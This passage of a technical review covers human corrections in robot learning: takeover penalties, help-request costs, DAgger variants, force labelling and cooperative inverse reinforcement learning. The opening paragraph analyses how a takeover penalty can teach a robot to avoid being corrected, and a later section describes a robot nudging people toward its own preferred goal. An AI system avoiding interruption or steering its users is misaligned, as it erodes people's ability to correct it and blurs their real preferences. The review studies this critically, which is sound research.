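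More seriously, the robot might learn to avoid being corrected. Takeovers become less frequent when the robot drives better, but also when the person has less opportunity to step in, and a penalty for takeovers does not distinguish between the two. Safe interruptibility requires the robot to be neutral about interruptions, whereas the penalty deliberately gives it a preference for avoiding them. A simulated car that controls only its steering and speed has few harmful ways to act on that preference, and the HACO experiments did not look for such behavior. For a more capable robot, a falling takeover rate would be poor evidence of safety unless researchers also tested the robot alone and separately checked that people could still take over whenever they wanted to.

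### Charging for failure as well as help

One way to discourage timidity is to penalize failure too. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) measure demonstrations and failures in human time. A demonstration counts as 1 unit and a failure as 5, because somebody has to recover the robot. Before each attempt, the system predicts how likely each controller is to succeed from that starting point and picks the one expected to take the least human time.

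If the robot's own controller succeeds with probability p, using it carries an expected penalty of 5(1 − p). Asking for a demonstration carries a penalty of 1, assuming people always succeed. The penalties are equal at p = 0.8, so the robot should ask for help below that and work alone above it. In practice, the system raises its estimates of success for controllers it has little recent experience with, so that it tries them often enough to learn how good they are.

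By the same calculation, the threshold is about 0.67 if the penalty for failure is 3 and 0.86 if it is 7. Rigter and colleagues tested all three penalties in a simulated block-pushing task with 1,200 attempts. The average number of demonstrations rose from 281 to 332 to 421 as the penalty increased. Running out of time counted as a failure, so a robot that did nothing would have received the full penalty.

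The real robot had to drive through a partly closed door. Over 400 attempts, it asked for 142 demonstrations and had a total cost of 442. A comparison robot that received the same number of demonstrations, all at the start, had a cost of 517. Given the costs assigned to demonstrations and failures, these totals imply 60 failures for the first robot and 75 for the second. Each was run only once. In a simulated version of a similar task, the best fixed schedule of demonstrations had a slightly lower cost than asking (349 against 358).

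Here the penalty for using human time determines who controls the robot. It isn't part of the reward that the robot's own controller learns from, so it can't directly make that controller timid. It does affect which demonstrations the controller sees, apparently for the better. In the block-pushing task, with a limit of 120 demonstrations, the researchers tested the learned controller by itself after every attempt. The controller reached a high success rate sooner when the robot chose when to ask than when it received all of the demonstrations first.

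Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, keep the two apart in a similar way. Two of them also worked on HACO, and their method, AIM, again learns a value that reflects human takeovers. Training pushes this value towards −1 for the expert's actions and towards +1 for robot actions that differ too much from the expert's. The robot asks for help when the value is in the top 5% of those for situations it has met on its own, rather than steering away from high values. The expert then stays in control until the robot's actions nearly match the expert's. The robot's policy learns only by imitating the expert, so a wrong estimate of when the expert would step in may waste the expert's time, but the policy isn't trained to minimize that estimate.

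With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, a simulated car trained by AIM succeeded in 82% of episodes when tested alone. The expert it imitated succeeded in 84%, and the best comparison method reached 62%. One of AIM's updates passes values back to earlier states, which lets the car request help before it gets into trouble. When the researchers removed this update, AIM's success rate fell to 57%.

The expert in these experiments was a trained neural network, which never tires or intervenes late, so the experiments don't test AIM against the problem that led to HACO's use of the cosine. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) proposes a related method, PVP4Real, for machines such as delivery robots.

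### Rescues that flatter earlier mistakes

HIL-SERL, a method for training robot arms in the real world, does not penalize the robot when a person takes over. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a person can take control of the arm at any time with a SpaceMouse, a device for steering in three dimensions. A classifier gives a positive reward if it detects that the task is complete and zero otherwise. The robot learns from 20 to 30 initial demonstrations, its own attempts and the person's corrections.

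Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success on almost all of their tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The tasks included fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The average success rate was about twice that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data. They consider the human corrections crucial, especially for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch.

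The value update in HIL-SERL uses a next action chosen by the robot's own policy. The learned values should therefore not account for the person taking over, according to Langlois and Everitt's analysis. But their convergence proofs are for algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, while HIL-SERL uses neural networks to estimate values from camera images.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that the person's help does affect the learned values. They divide a rescued attempt into three stages: the robot acts normally, the robot goes wrong, and the person finishes the job. Training passes the final reward back through all three stages, so the robot's mistake gets credit for a success that happened only because the person corrected the error. The policy favors actions with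 high values, so it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

With a separate value for every action, the credit would have to pass through the action the robot wanted to take when the person stepped in, and that action never led to success. A neural network has to estimate that action's value from similar cases, and the closest ones may be the person's successful actions in nearly the same position. This seems the most likely way for the credit to reach the robot's earlier mistake, although Liu and colleagues describe the problem more generally. How wrong the value is also depends on the robot's skill. If the robot could make the same recovery itself, the earlier mistake would do little harm and its high value would be nearly correct.

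Their method, PACT, tries to find the faulty stretch and lower its values. A small model trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how far along the task is. If the estimate drops before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as suspect. It then compares the values of the two actions at the moment of takeover, assuming the person's should be higher. Suppose the robot's action has a value of 0.8 and the person's 0.6. PACT subtracts the difference, 0.2, from the target at the end of the suspect stretch, and smaller amounts further back, where it is less clear that the robot had gone wrong. If the person's action has the higher value, PACT leaves the targets unchanged.

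On five tasks with a real arm, PACT achieved an average final success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. People were in control for 32.3% of training steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL. Much of the improvement in success came from the hardest task, an assembly job in which the rate rose from 10% to 62.5%; without that task, the averages would be 87.5% for PACT and 70% for HIL-SERL. PACT also pulls the policy directly towards the person's actions and away from the ones that led to takeovers, so the benefit of correcting the values cannot be determined from these results alone.

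Two later papers start from related ideas. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also says that a rescue can raise the values of earlier mistakes, but notes that PACT only compares two actions with each other, so the value of the person's action may still be too low. It therefore learns a separate reference value from successful human experience. *Res-HIL* (2026) limits what reinforcement learning can change by keeping a policy learned by imitation fixed and learning only adjustments to it. However, it also uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward, which again raises the question of what a robot learns when interventions affect its score.

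It is unclear whether the inflated values do lasting harm. HIL-SERL's 58% in Liu and colleagues' comparison is well below the near-perfect results that Luo and colleagues report for it, but the tasks and the arm were different, and training lasted 81 minutes on average. HIL-SERL might have caught up with another hour of practice, in which case crediting the robot with the person's rescues mainly slows learning. But if its performance would have levelled off, some of what the arm had learned worked only with a person ready to correct its mistakes.

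## Manipulation policies trained on hand corrections and tested alone

Many current robot arms run a policy, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and joint positions directly into the next movements. They have no reward function for a correction to update. When an owner corrects how such an arm carries a mug, the correction is added to a dataset, and retraining makes the network more likely to repeat the corrected movement.

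### Correcting the policy instead of the objective

The simplest way to train such a policy is to have it imitate demonstrations. This has a known weakness called covariate shift, in which small errors take the robot into situations that no demonstration covers, and it makes larger errors there. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses this by collecting data while the robot's own policy is running. In the original version, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot reached, and the policy retrains on everything collected so far. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people find it hard to label a robot arm's recorded movements this way, partly because an arm has so many joints to specify.

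The human-gated form, HG-DAgger, lets the person act instead of label. They watch the robot, take control when it goes wrong and hand control back afterwards. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, write the rule as

π(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_θ(x)

where π_H is the person's behaviour, π_θ is the robot's policy, and g is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. The robot then retrains, and the next round begins.

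Like the mug-carrying arm of 2017, a robot trained this way uses a correction as information and does not plan on being helped, because it has no model of what people will do. It also avoids the original form of the missing-feature problem, since nobody has to list features in advance.

The 2017 rule learns a weight on height that also applies at a second table. HG-DAgger trains a policy only on examples of what to do, so its performance at a second table depends on how well the network generalizes. HG-DAgger also treats the person's action as the correct one to copy, whereas the 2017 rule treats a push as noisy evidence of what the person wants.

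The remaining concern is dependence on intervention, which the designer can introduce by choosing the wrong quantity to record as the robot's action.

### A lid that needs ten newtons

Suppose a robot arm has to press on a lid with 10 newtons to click it shut. The policy presses with 6 newtons, and the robot's owner pushes on the arm to add the other 4. The lid closes, and the run goes into the training data as a success. The arm's behavior next time depends on what was logged.

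| What the log records as the action | Recorded value | When the arm works alone |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own command | 6 N | Presses with 6 N, and the lid stays open |
| The person's share, used in place of the policy's command | 4 N | Presses with 4 N, and the lid stays open |
| The person's share, added to the policy's command | 4 N | Presses with 10 N, and the lid closes |
| The total force on the lid | 10 N | Presses with 10 N, and the lid closes |
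| The resulting motion | 2 mm down | Depends on how stiff the arm is |

The top row shows the most direct way for a policy to become dependent on human help. In the data, a force of 6 newtons is followed by a closed lid, but the lid closed only because someone was helping.

An arm trained on the recorded motion may press too lightly to close the lid, even though the recording correctly shows the lid going down by 2 mm. Under impedance control, the arm presses in proportion to its distance from the target. If the target is the closed position and the lid is stuck 2 mm above it, an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre presses with 2 newtons, less than it did before the correction. It would need a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre to press with 10 newtons. A controller that kept increasing its force until the lid reached the target would also close the lid, if its motors were strong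 enough.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compliant Residual DAgger* against recording position alone, because the position may reflect the force of the person's correction, so the same command will have a different result when the robot is tested without that person. *Multimodal and Force-Matched Imitation Learning with a See-Through Visuotactile Sensor* (2023) describes the same limitation in demonstrations that people give by pushing the robot, but adds that a recorded path can be enough when the robot moves freely or barely presses on anything.

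One remedy is to convert force into position. *DexForce* (2025) uses the recorded fingertip position and the measured contact force to compute a target beyond the surface. If the arm acts like a simple spring, the target's distance past the point of contact is the force divided by the stiffness, so the target for the lid would be 10 mm further down. The arm can't reach that target, so it presses on the lid with the 10 newtons.

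In *KineDex* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an operator wears a robotic hand like a glove and guides it through tasks such as twisting a cap or pressing a syringe. The policy learns to predict joint positions and fingertip forces, and a controller uses the forces to move the position targets past the object's surface so that the fingers press on it. Over nine tasks with 20 trials each, the hand succeeded by itself in 74.4% of trials. With force control switched off and the training unchanged, success fell to 16.7%, because the fingers often touched an object without pressing hard enough.

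Motion can still be a good enough label for some contact tasks. In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) train two arms to follow the joint positions recorded while a person guided them by hand. Working alone, the arms fitted a battery into a remote control in 85% of trials, a task that includes a forceful final push. In both this study and *KineDex*, a person guides the robot throughout each demonstration, so neither study tests a log that mixes the robot's effort with a person's.

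### Pushing an arm while its policy runs

In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, a person holds a handle on the end of the arm and pushes while the policy keeps running, so they can feel the motion the policy is commanding and adjust it. The arm uses admittance control, meaning it moves in response to measured force. Its stiffness is about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons displaces it by about a centimetre. A button on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends, and a force sensor measures contact forces during the task.

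Xu and colleagues leave the original policy unchanged and train a small second policy, the residual policy, to adjust the movements it plans. Once a second, the original policy uses images and the robot's own position to plan about three seconds of movement. The residual policy runs 50 times a second and also receives force readings. It outputs a change to the planned position and orientation, along with the force and torque that the arm should feel from contact. The controller uses both outputs.

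In the lid example, the residual policy would learn an extra downward movement and a target contact force of 10 newtons. The target includes the person's 4 newtons because it is the total force needed to close the lid, not just the force the motors were supplying. The design therefore combines the two rows of the table in which the lid closes with a known force.

The residual policy also has to make no change when no correction is needed. When Xu and colleagues trained it only on correction runs, which concentrate on a few difficult moments, it could behave badly elsewhere. For one task, they included the stretches in which nobody corrected the arm and labelled them as requiring no change. For the other, in 15 of the 50 runs, a person held the handle throughout and marked everything as a correction, even when barely pushing.

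The two tasks were flipping up books that lay flat on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. Each version of the robot made 20 attempts alone. After 50 correction runs, success rose from 40% to 100% with the books and from 20% to 70% with the belt. When the same kind of residual policy learned from full takeovers instead, its success rate was 45 percentage points lower with the books and 30 lower with the belt, and it sometimes learned large, jerky movements.

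The full system beat the best version without force by 45 points on the book task and 20 on the belt task. In the last stage of the book task, the robot has to press the books against the side of the shelf so that they stand up. The full system always managed this, while the success rate of a residual policy without force fell from 70% to 35% at that stage. This policy had neither force readings as inputs nor target forces as outputs, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

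The headline success rates probably overstate the method's performance slightly. The researchers tried the residual policy with and without the original policy's planned action as an extra input, and reported the better version for each task. The other version succeeded 75% of the time on the book task and 25% on the belt task, where it barely beat the original policy.

### Signs that a person is there

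Even with the right label, a policy can learn to depend on something that appears only when a person is present. Suppose a camera films the owner pressing the arm down on the lid. Frames with a hand are labeled 10 newtons, while frames without one come from runs where the policy pressed with 6. A network can fit all these examples by pressing hard only when a hand is in the frame. It would then fail once the owner left, as with the grip-strength feature discussed earlier.

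A force reading can have the same effect if the sensor picks up the person's push as well as the contact. The policy could learn to follow the push, which is absent when the robot works alone. Xu and colleagues' residual policy cannot depend entirely on such a cue, since it flipped the books every time with nobody holding the handle. Their runs with a hand on the handle throughout may also have helped, because the hand's presence in those runs does not mean that a large correction is coming. They report no test that varies only the hand's visibility or its effect on the sensor.

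The measurements of how a person visible on camera affects the robot's performance come from hand-guided demonstrations. In *KineDex*, a camera in front of the workspace films both the operator and the robot. Zhang and colleagues normally remove the operator from the video and fill in the background before training. When they skipped this step, the robot failed all 180 trials across the nine tasks.

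Yao and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their robot has cameras on the wrists of its arms and one overhead. They black out small areas around the operator's hands in the images, and black out the same areas when the arms work alone so that the images match.

| Task | Hands left visible in training | Hands painted out | Hand areas blacked out in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacking cups | 80% | 85% | 90% |
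| Inserting a battery | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| Clearing a table | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Folding shorts | 90% | 80% | 100% |

The difference from *KineDex* may come from how much of the image the person fills, but the robots, tasks and training methods also differ. Painting out the hands gave worse results than leaving them in on two of the four tasks, and the researchers link this to visual artefacts. Removing the person can therefore introduce a new difference between training and use.

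*HALO* (2026) also paints the operator's hands out of the images. *SkillWeave* (2026) keeps the original images and trains the network to attend to the object the robot is handling. *DexForce* replays each recorded movement without the person and trains on the new recording, so the images and forces come from a robot acting alone.

These results show that a policy can fail badly when the person is suddenly absent, but not how often a policy trained on corrections learns to behave well only when it detects a correction. The hand's presence can indicate which action is right in correction data, but not in a demonstration, where the person is there from start to finish.

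### Blending the two commands

People can avoid both cues by correcting the robot from a distance. In *BlenDAgger*, they use a virtual-reality controller or a SpaceMouse and never push on the arm. Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy learns better if the person shares control during a correction instead of taking over completely. The arm carries out

π(x) = (1 − α) π_H(x) + α π_θ(x)

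where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the person has full control, as in HG-DAgger. At α = 1, the policy does.

The robot computes α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, using three quantities. S is the cosine similarity between the two commands, so it is 1 when they point the same way. C is the policy's confidence, which is high when the current situation resembles its training data. M is how far the person moves the controller, up to a maximum of 1. The target for α is

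α = f(S, M) × f(C, M), with f(w, M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

Suppose S and C are both 0.9. If the person nudges the controller to 0.2, α is about 0.78, so the policy keeps most of the control. If they move it all the way, α is practically zero. A light nudge against the policy's command also gives the person nearly full control. The robot averages each new target for α with the previous value to avoid sudden changes.

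The blended command moves the arm and is also the label for retraining. This is similar to recording the total force on the lid, except that the blend averages movement commands instead of summing forces. Smith and colleagues tested the choice of label on a simulated coffee task by executing the blended command but training on the person's part alone. Over three successive rounds, the policy succeeded in 0%, 5% and 23% of attempts, compared with averages of 8%, 15% and 27% for the normal method. The gap was small by the third round, but the result favours recording the command the robot executed.

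For the main comparison, two of the researchers corrected robots on five tasks. In simulation, the robot prepared coffee, put food in a microwave or moved an object to a cupboard. A real arm put a can in a cupboard and shut the door, or scooped almonds into a bag. Each method had five rounds of corrections, with 10 runs per round in simulation and 15 on the real arm. After each round, the researchers tested the policy without human help, for 100 attempts in simulation or 20 on the real arm.

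| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real) | 15% | 50% |
| Stowing a can (real) | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing coffee (simulated) | 19% | 27% |
| Microwave (simulated) | 5% | 12% |
| Moving an object to a cupboard (simulated) | about 90% | about 90% |

On the last task, BlenDAgger reached 85% with a third fewer correction runs. On the real arm, the gains of 35 and 30 percentage points were 10 successes against 3, and 14 against 8. The second difference could be chance by an ordinary significance test, but BlenDAgger was ahead after every round on both real-arm tasks. On the coffee task, HG-DAgger averaged 5% after three rounds and later reached 19%, so part of BlenDAgger's advantage there may come from learning faster.

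The exact formula for α doesn't seem to explain the improvement. With α fixed at 0.5, the robot still scored 15% on the coffee task after three rounds, compared with 5% for HG-DAgger. Blending made the changes between robot and human control 57% smoother, and the corrected movements stayed 14% closer to the training data. Smith and colleagues suggest that both may have helped. The full formula mainly lets people regain control quickly. With the full formula, the arm followed their command closely after a median of 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds when α was fixed.

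### Corrections from novices

Smith and colleagues also ran a study with 14 people who had little experience with robots. Each person worked on one of the two real tasks and used each method to correct two policies, five trials at a time. These were the original policy and one that had already received a round of expert corrections. The participants used a SpaceMouse, which is easier to learn than the virtual-reality controller.

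With BlenDAgger, participants completed successful runs faster and spent fewer steps intervening. The study found no clear difference in their workload or willingness to intervene. Participants did not rate the robot's motion as smoother, although the measured changes of control were smoother.

Policies trained on the participants' BlenDAgger data improved in all four conditions (two rounds on each of two tasks) and beat those trained on HG-DAgger data in three. The gains were smaller than with the experts' data. On the almond task, novices' HG-DAgger data made the policy worse, and it failed every attempt in both rounds. Averaging the policy's command with the person's may limit the damage from clumsy input, but it would also weaken a good correction whenever the policy is confident and wrong. Experts had prepared the second policy, so the study did not test how a robot learns from novices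 over several rounds.

### What to keep from a corrected run

A corrected run contains both the robot's actions and the person's, so the designer must decide whether to train on both. For their real-world tasks, Smith and colleagues discarded the stretches in which the policy acted alone, because training on them lowered performance. They think these stretches were lower in quality than those in simulation.

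Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Pixel-UMI* for a two-armed mobile robot. They first trained it on demonstrations people gave with handheld grippers, which record movement but not force. After this training, the robot was poor at folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket. An operator then corrected it with virtual-reality controllers over two rounds, and the researchers collected 60 successful runs per task in each round.

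The robot was scored over 20 attempts without a person on task progress, which gives partial credit for completed stages. When it trained on whole corrected runs, its average progress across the two tasks rose from 6.82% to 50.68% after one round and 79.77% after two. When it trained only on the segments the operator controlled, the average reached 47.27% after one round and 69.77% after two.

The whole runs show the robot how to continue after a correction and how to handle the parts of the task that needed no help. They also contain more data from the real robot, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. Every run ended in success, so a person had managed to correct any mistakes the robot made. Training on whole runs still teaches the robot to copy those mistakes, and this risk grows as the policy that collects the data gets worse.

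In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a model on both good and bad actions, with a label on each. The model, built by the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. A separate value function estimates how many steps remain before the task succeeds. Each label indicates whether the action improved matters by more than a set threshold. In use, the researchers ask the model for actions labeled as improvements.

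Human corrections always get the favourable label, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but that is a strong assumption, given that in *Q-OIL* the person's action was often no better than the robot's. They also acknowledge that interrupting the robot is disruptive, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections cannot improve subtle aspects such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone.

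For one task, assembling cardboard boxes in a factory setting, each of two training rounds included 600 autonomous trials and 360 with interventions. After the second round, the robot completed about twice as many boxes an hour as it had at the start, and it folded and labelled them within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the corrections. The model also reached over 90% success at folding T-shirts and shorts after a round without corrections, and 97% in a stricter test with one T-shirt. The value function for the box task was trained partly on rescued runs, so it may have assigned too high a value to mistakes made before a rescue.

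Researchers now use mixed data of this kind on a larger scale. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, starts from policies trained on demonstrations and expert corrections. It compares its own method with a version of the π∗0.6 method, and trains that version on successful runs, failed runs and human takeovers.

### Success alone and help still needed

All of these studies test the robot without a person, so none relies on success rates that include human help. They report much less about how much help the robot still needs.

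| Study | How people correct the robot | What the test without a person measures | What the study reports about human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Controller, blended with the policy | Success | Time and intervention steps during data collection |
| Xu and colleagues | Force on a handle | Success | No count of interventions |
| Wu and colleagues | A linked pair of control arms | Success | Share of steps under human control during data collection |
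| Liu and colleagues, *Pixel-UMI* | Virtual-reality controllers | Task progress | Number of corrected runs |
| Amin and colleagues | Remote operation | Success and tasks per hour | Number of trials with interventions |

*RoboCopilot* shows why the two measures can differ. The operator moves a pair of control arms that match the robot's and transmit scaled-down forces from the robot. While the policy runs, the control arms follow the robot, so the operator can take over without a jolt. On a task that involved picking up metal beams, policies retrained on all the data succeeded at 77.7% of test positions, compared with 66.7% for policies trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations.

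A longer task in a toy kitchen required the robot to open a cabinet, pick up a tomato, put it in a pot and turn a dial. The robot never completed the whole sequence when trained on 45 ordinary demonstrations, but did so in 30% of attempts when trained on 15 demonstrations and 30 corrected runs. As the total number of runs rose from 30 to 45, the share of steps under human control fell from 65% to 52%.

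Those percentages appear to cover the whole dataset. If they do, they fell mostly because the 15 demonstrations, which people controlled entirely, became a smaller share of the data. Judging by the dataset sizes, people controlled the robot for about a fifth of the steps in each later batch. Although the robot acted by itself the rest of the time, the policy trained on the first 30 runs completed the whole task alone in only 20% of attempts. When each stage of a task depends on the one before, a few steps of help can decide whether the robot completes it.

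Wu and colleagues say that a falling need for intervention is a useful sign of when to stop collecting data. That sign can come too early, as it did with Yin and colleagues' pick-and-place robot, whose operator stopped intervening before the robot could work reliably alone.

The success rate also doesn't show how much help an arm still needs. If the lid takes 10 newtons, an arm that presses with 9.5 fails every time, just like one that presses with 6, even though the owner has to add only half a newton instead of 4. Counting interventions would not distinguish the two arms either, because each lid still needs one. A researcher would have to measure how hard the owner pushes to see the improvement.

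An increase in the size of the person's corrections can also be an early sign that training is going wrong. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues updated the residual policy after every ten new correction runs instead of training it once on all 50. The person had to make larger corrections as the updates went on. When the researchers tested the final policy alone on the book task, the robot inserted its fingers too high every time.

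## Tasks in which the robot should count on the person

If a robot is tested without a person's help, any help it still needs counts as a shortcoming. That standard makes sense for a robot arm whose owner wants to walk away while it carries her mug. It is less obviously right when she will be standing there anyway and only she knows what she wants, and it is wrong when the task requires both of them.

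The case for counting on the person starts from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game that Losey and colleagues describe in a footnote as the most general formulation of their problem. Its solution gives the best behaviour for both the person and the robot, with the robot taking into account what the person will do next.

### A game with one reward and two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines CIRL as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human knows the reward's parameters, θ, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over them. At each step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. The best solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The reward includes no bonus for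 teaching or learning, but both can increase the total because a robot that knows more about θ can choose better actions.

In one example, a human makes two items, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

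In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot assumes this, acting that way is not always the person's best response.

In a simulation with 500 random sets of reward weights, a simulated human taught a robot by steering it around a grid for the first half of each game. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and acted alone. Its regret in that half was much lower when the human had chosen a path that showed it several rewarding areas than when the human had gone straight to the best one and stayed there. This is evidence about the robot's autonomous performance, although no real person did any teaching.

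The second half of these games also limits how far CIRL supports reliance, because the human has stopped acting and the robot can learn nothing more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's best policy is then to maximize reward for the average θ under its current belief. A robot that has solved the game therefore relies on the person until she stops acting and then plans alone, provided it knows when she will stop.

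The robot also has to know how the person will behave. The method for finding the best pair of policies assumes that someone can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality." In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, whose performance they measure against the best pair of policies in hindsight.

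*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues for assistance games because they give an assistant a reason to interact with its user and resolve its uncertainty. There is some evidence that the resulting behaviour carries over to human partners. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant trained with a simulated partner learned to infer which fruit the partner wanted, and it could still do so when a human replaced the simulation.

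### Plans with a gap for the answer

A plan can depend on feedback that the robot does not have yet. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a robot and a person making a meal. The person wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the robot does not know which. The robot and the person can each prepare one portion per round.

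The robot can prepare meat first, since both recipes need it, and then add whichever ingredient the person adds, bread or tomatoes. Either meal can then be ready in two rounds. A robot working alone would need three rounds for the sandwich or four for the soup, and would have to guess which to make.

Such plans take a lot of computation. The original method considers every rule that the person might use to turn a recipe into an action. With four actions and ten recipes, there are 4¹⁰ such rules, about a million, for each action the robot could take. Malik and colleagues instead work out how the person would respond to each robot plan, which leaves only the robot's four actions to search at each step. This makes exact solvers several orders of magnitude faster. Their method also allows for people who choose imperfectly, as long as the robot knows how the value of each choice affects the person's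 probability of making it. Planning for a seven-joint arm is still a far larger problem than planning for a kitchen with three ingredients.

The mug gives a simpler case, again with invented numbers. Suppose the mug is equally likely to belong on the left or the right of the table. If the arm pauses in the middle, its owner always has to give it a small push, which takes 0.2 units of effort. If the arm guesses, half of the time she has to push it all the way across, which takes 0.6 units, for an average of 0.3. Pausing is better as long as the small push takes less than 0.3 units. The mug-carrying arm of 2017 would never pause for this reason, because it plans as if no one will push it.

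This advantage is real, and it comes from the information the owner provides. If she could say "left" without any effort, pausing would have no downside, and the arm would carry the mug the rest of the way. Counting on her labour would mean leaving the carrying to her even after the arm knew where the mug belonged. We can test which kind of reliance a plan involves by replacing the push with a word, and if the plan still works, it was relying on information.

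The arm should also rely less on the person for information as it learns. Once it is more than two-thirds sure which side is correct, guessing loses less than 0.2 on average, and pausing is no longer worthwhile. Learning doesn't reduce the arm's need for the person's labour, because the mug weighs the same however much the arm has learned.

Opponents of reliance can still object that the owner may have left. Suppose a correctly placed mug is worth 1 and a misplaced one nothing, and she is present with probability p. Pausing with no plan for what to do if nobody pushes is worth 0.8p, and guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.2p, so pausing wins only if she is there more than five times in six. The arm can avoid most of this risk by pausing briefly and then guessing if nobody pushes. That plan is worth 0.5 + 0.3p minus the loss from the delay, so it beats guessing at once whenever that loss is less than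 0.1p.

A harder objection is that pausing makes the robot need help routinely rather than occasionally. Over 100 mugs, an uncertain arm that pauses needs 100 pushes, while one that guesses needs about 50. The penalty on force favours pausing because the pushes are lighter, but it doesn't account for the interruptions. If each interruption warranted an added penalty of more than 0.2, guessing would be better. The owner might well prefer fixing the occasional mistake to being interrupted for every mug.

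### A joystick carries only information

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot through an interface such as a joystick while software helps to complete the task. Many of these systems are for people who cannot move their own arms easily. Because the robot's arm moves only when its motors act on the joystick command, the robot can count on the person for information but not for physical work.

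*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) summarizes an influential method by Javdani and colleagues. The robot estimates the probability of each possible goal from the person's inputs and chooses help that takes all of those probabilities into account. If two bottles stand ahead of the arm, it can move forward before it knows which one the person wants. The method uses the same QMDP approximation as the mug-carrying arm, so this robot doesn't plan actions to draw out more information either. The method also assumes that the person has chosen the right goal.

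Nikolaidis and colleagues drop that assumption. Their robot knows that one bottle is a better choice, for instance because the other is too heavy. It estimates the person's adaptability, α, which is the probability that they will switch to the goal the robot seems to be pursuing. If the estimate is high, the robot heads for the better bottle and expects the person to follow. If the person keeps resisting, the robot goes along with their choice.

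A penalty for disagreement produces this behaviour. Without one, the robot would always go to the better bottle, because the person's input cannot physically stop it. In the experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement reduced the reward by up to 0.32. Ignoring discounting, three steps at the maximum penalty cancel nearly all of the better bottle's extra reward.

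Fifty-one people used a joystick to guide a robot arm in clearing two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle should go first, and the researchers then assigned the higher value to the other one. In the mutual-adaptation group, 12 of 16 people guided the arm to the bottle they had not chosen at least once in three trials. In a group whose robot followed them, 15 of 17 kept to their first choice every time. People trusted the adapting robot more than one that ignored them (p = 0.010). Trust did not differ significantly between the adapting robot and the one that followed, though with groups this small the study could easily have missed a difference.

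The result shows that a robot can sometimes count on people to change course, but it also shows a problem for any robot that learns θ from the same inputs. The researchers had told the 12 people who switched that the robot "has a mind of its own," and the "better" bottle was better only in the robot's reward. A learning rule that treated their later joystick movements as evidence of what they wanted would attribute the robot's preference to them.

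Shared control of a robot that people push by hand avoids this mistake only because, as Li and Canberk point out, the robot learns nothing lasting from the corrections.

### When doing nothing is an answer

People also change what they do when they can see what a robot is planning. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024), 25 people online and 10 in person guided a robot to one of several objects. In half the trials, a display showed the probability the robot assigned to each object. With the display, online participants were more likely to let the robot continue by itself, and in-person participants used the joystick less (both p < 0.005).

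The researchers built this into their model of the person. Without a display, the model applies a penalty equal to the full size of each input. With a display, it multiplies that penalty by the probability the robot has shown for the person's true goal. The person then has much more reason to steer when the display shows that the robot is probably wrong, so doing nothing becomes evidence that the robot is right. In a further in-person study, Hoegerman and colleagues found that this combination of learning and communication outperformed systems with only one of the two.

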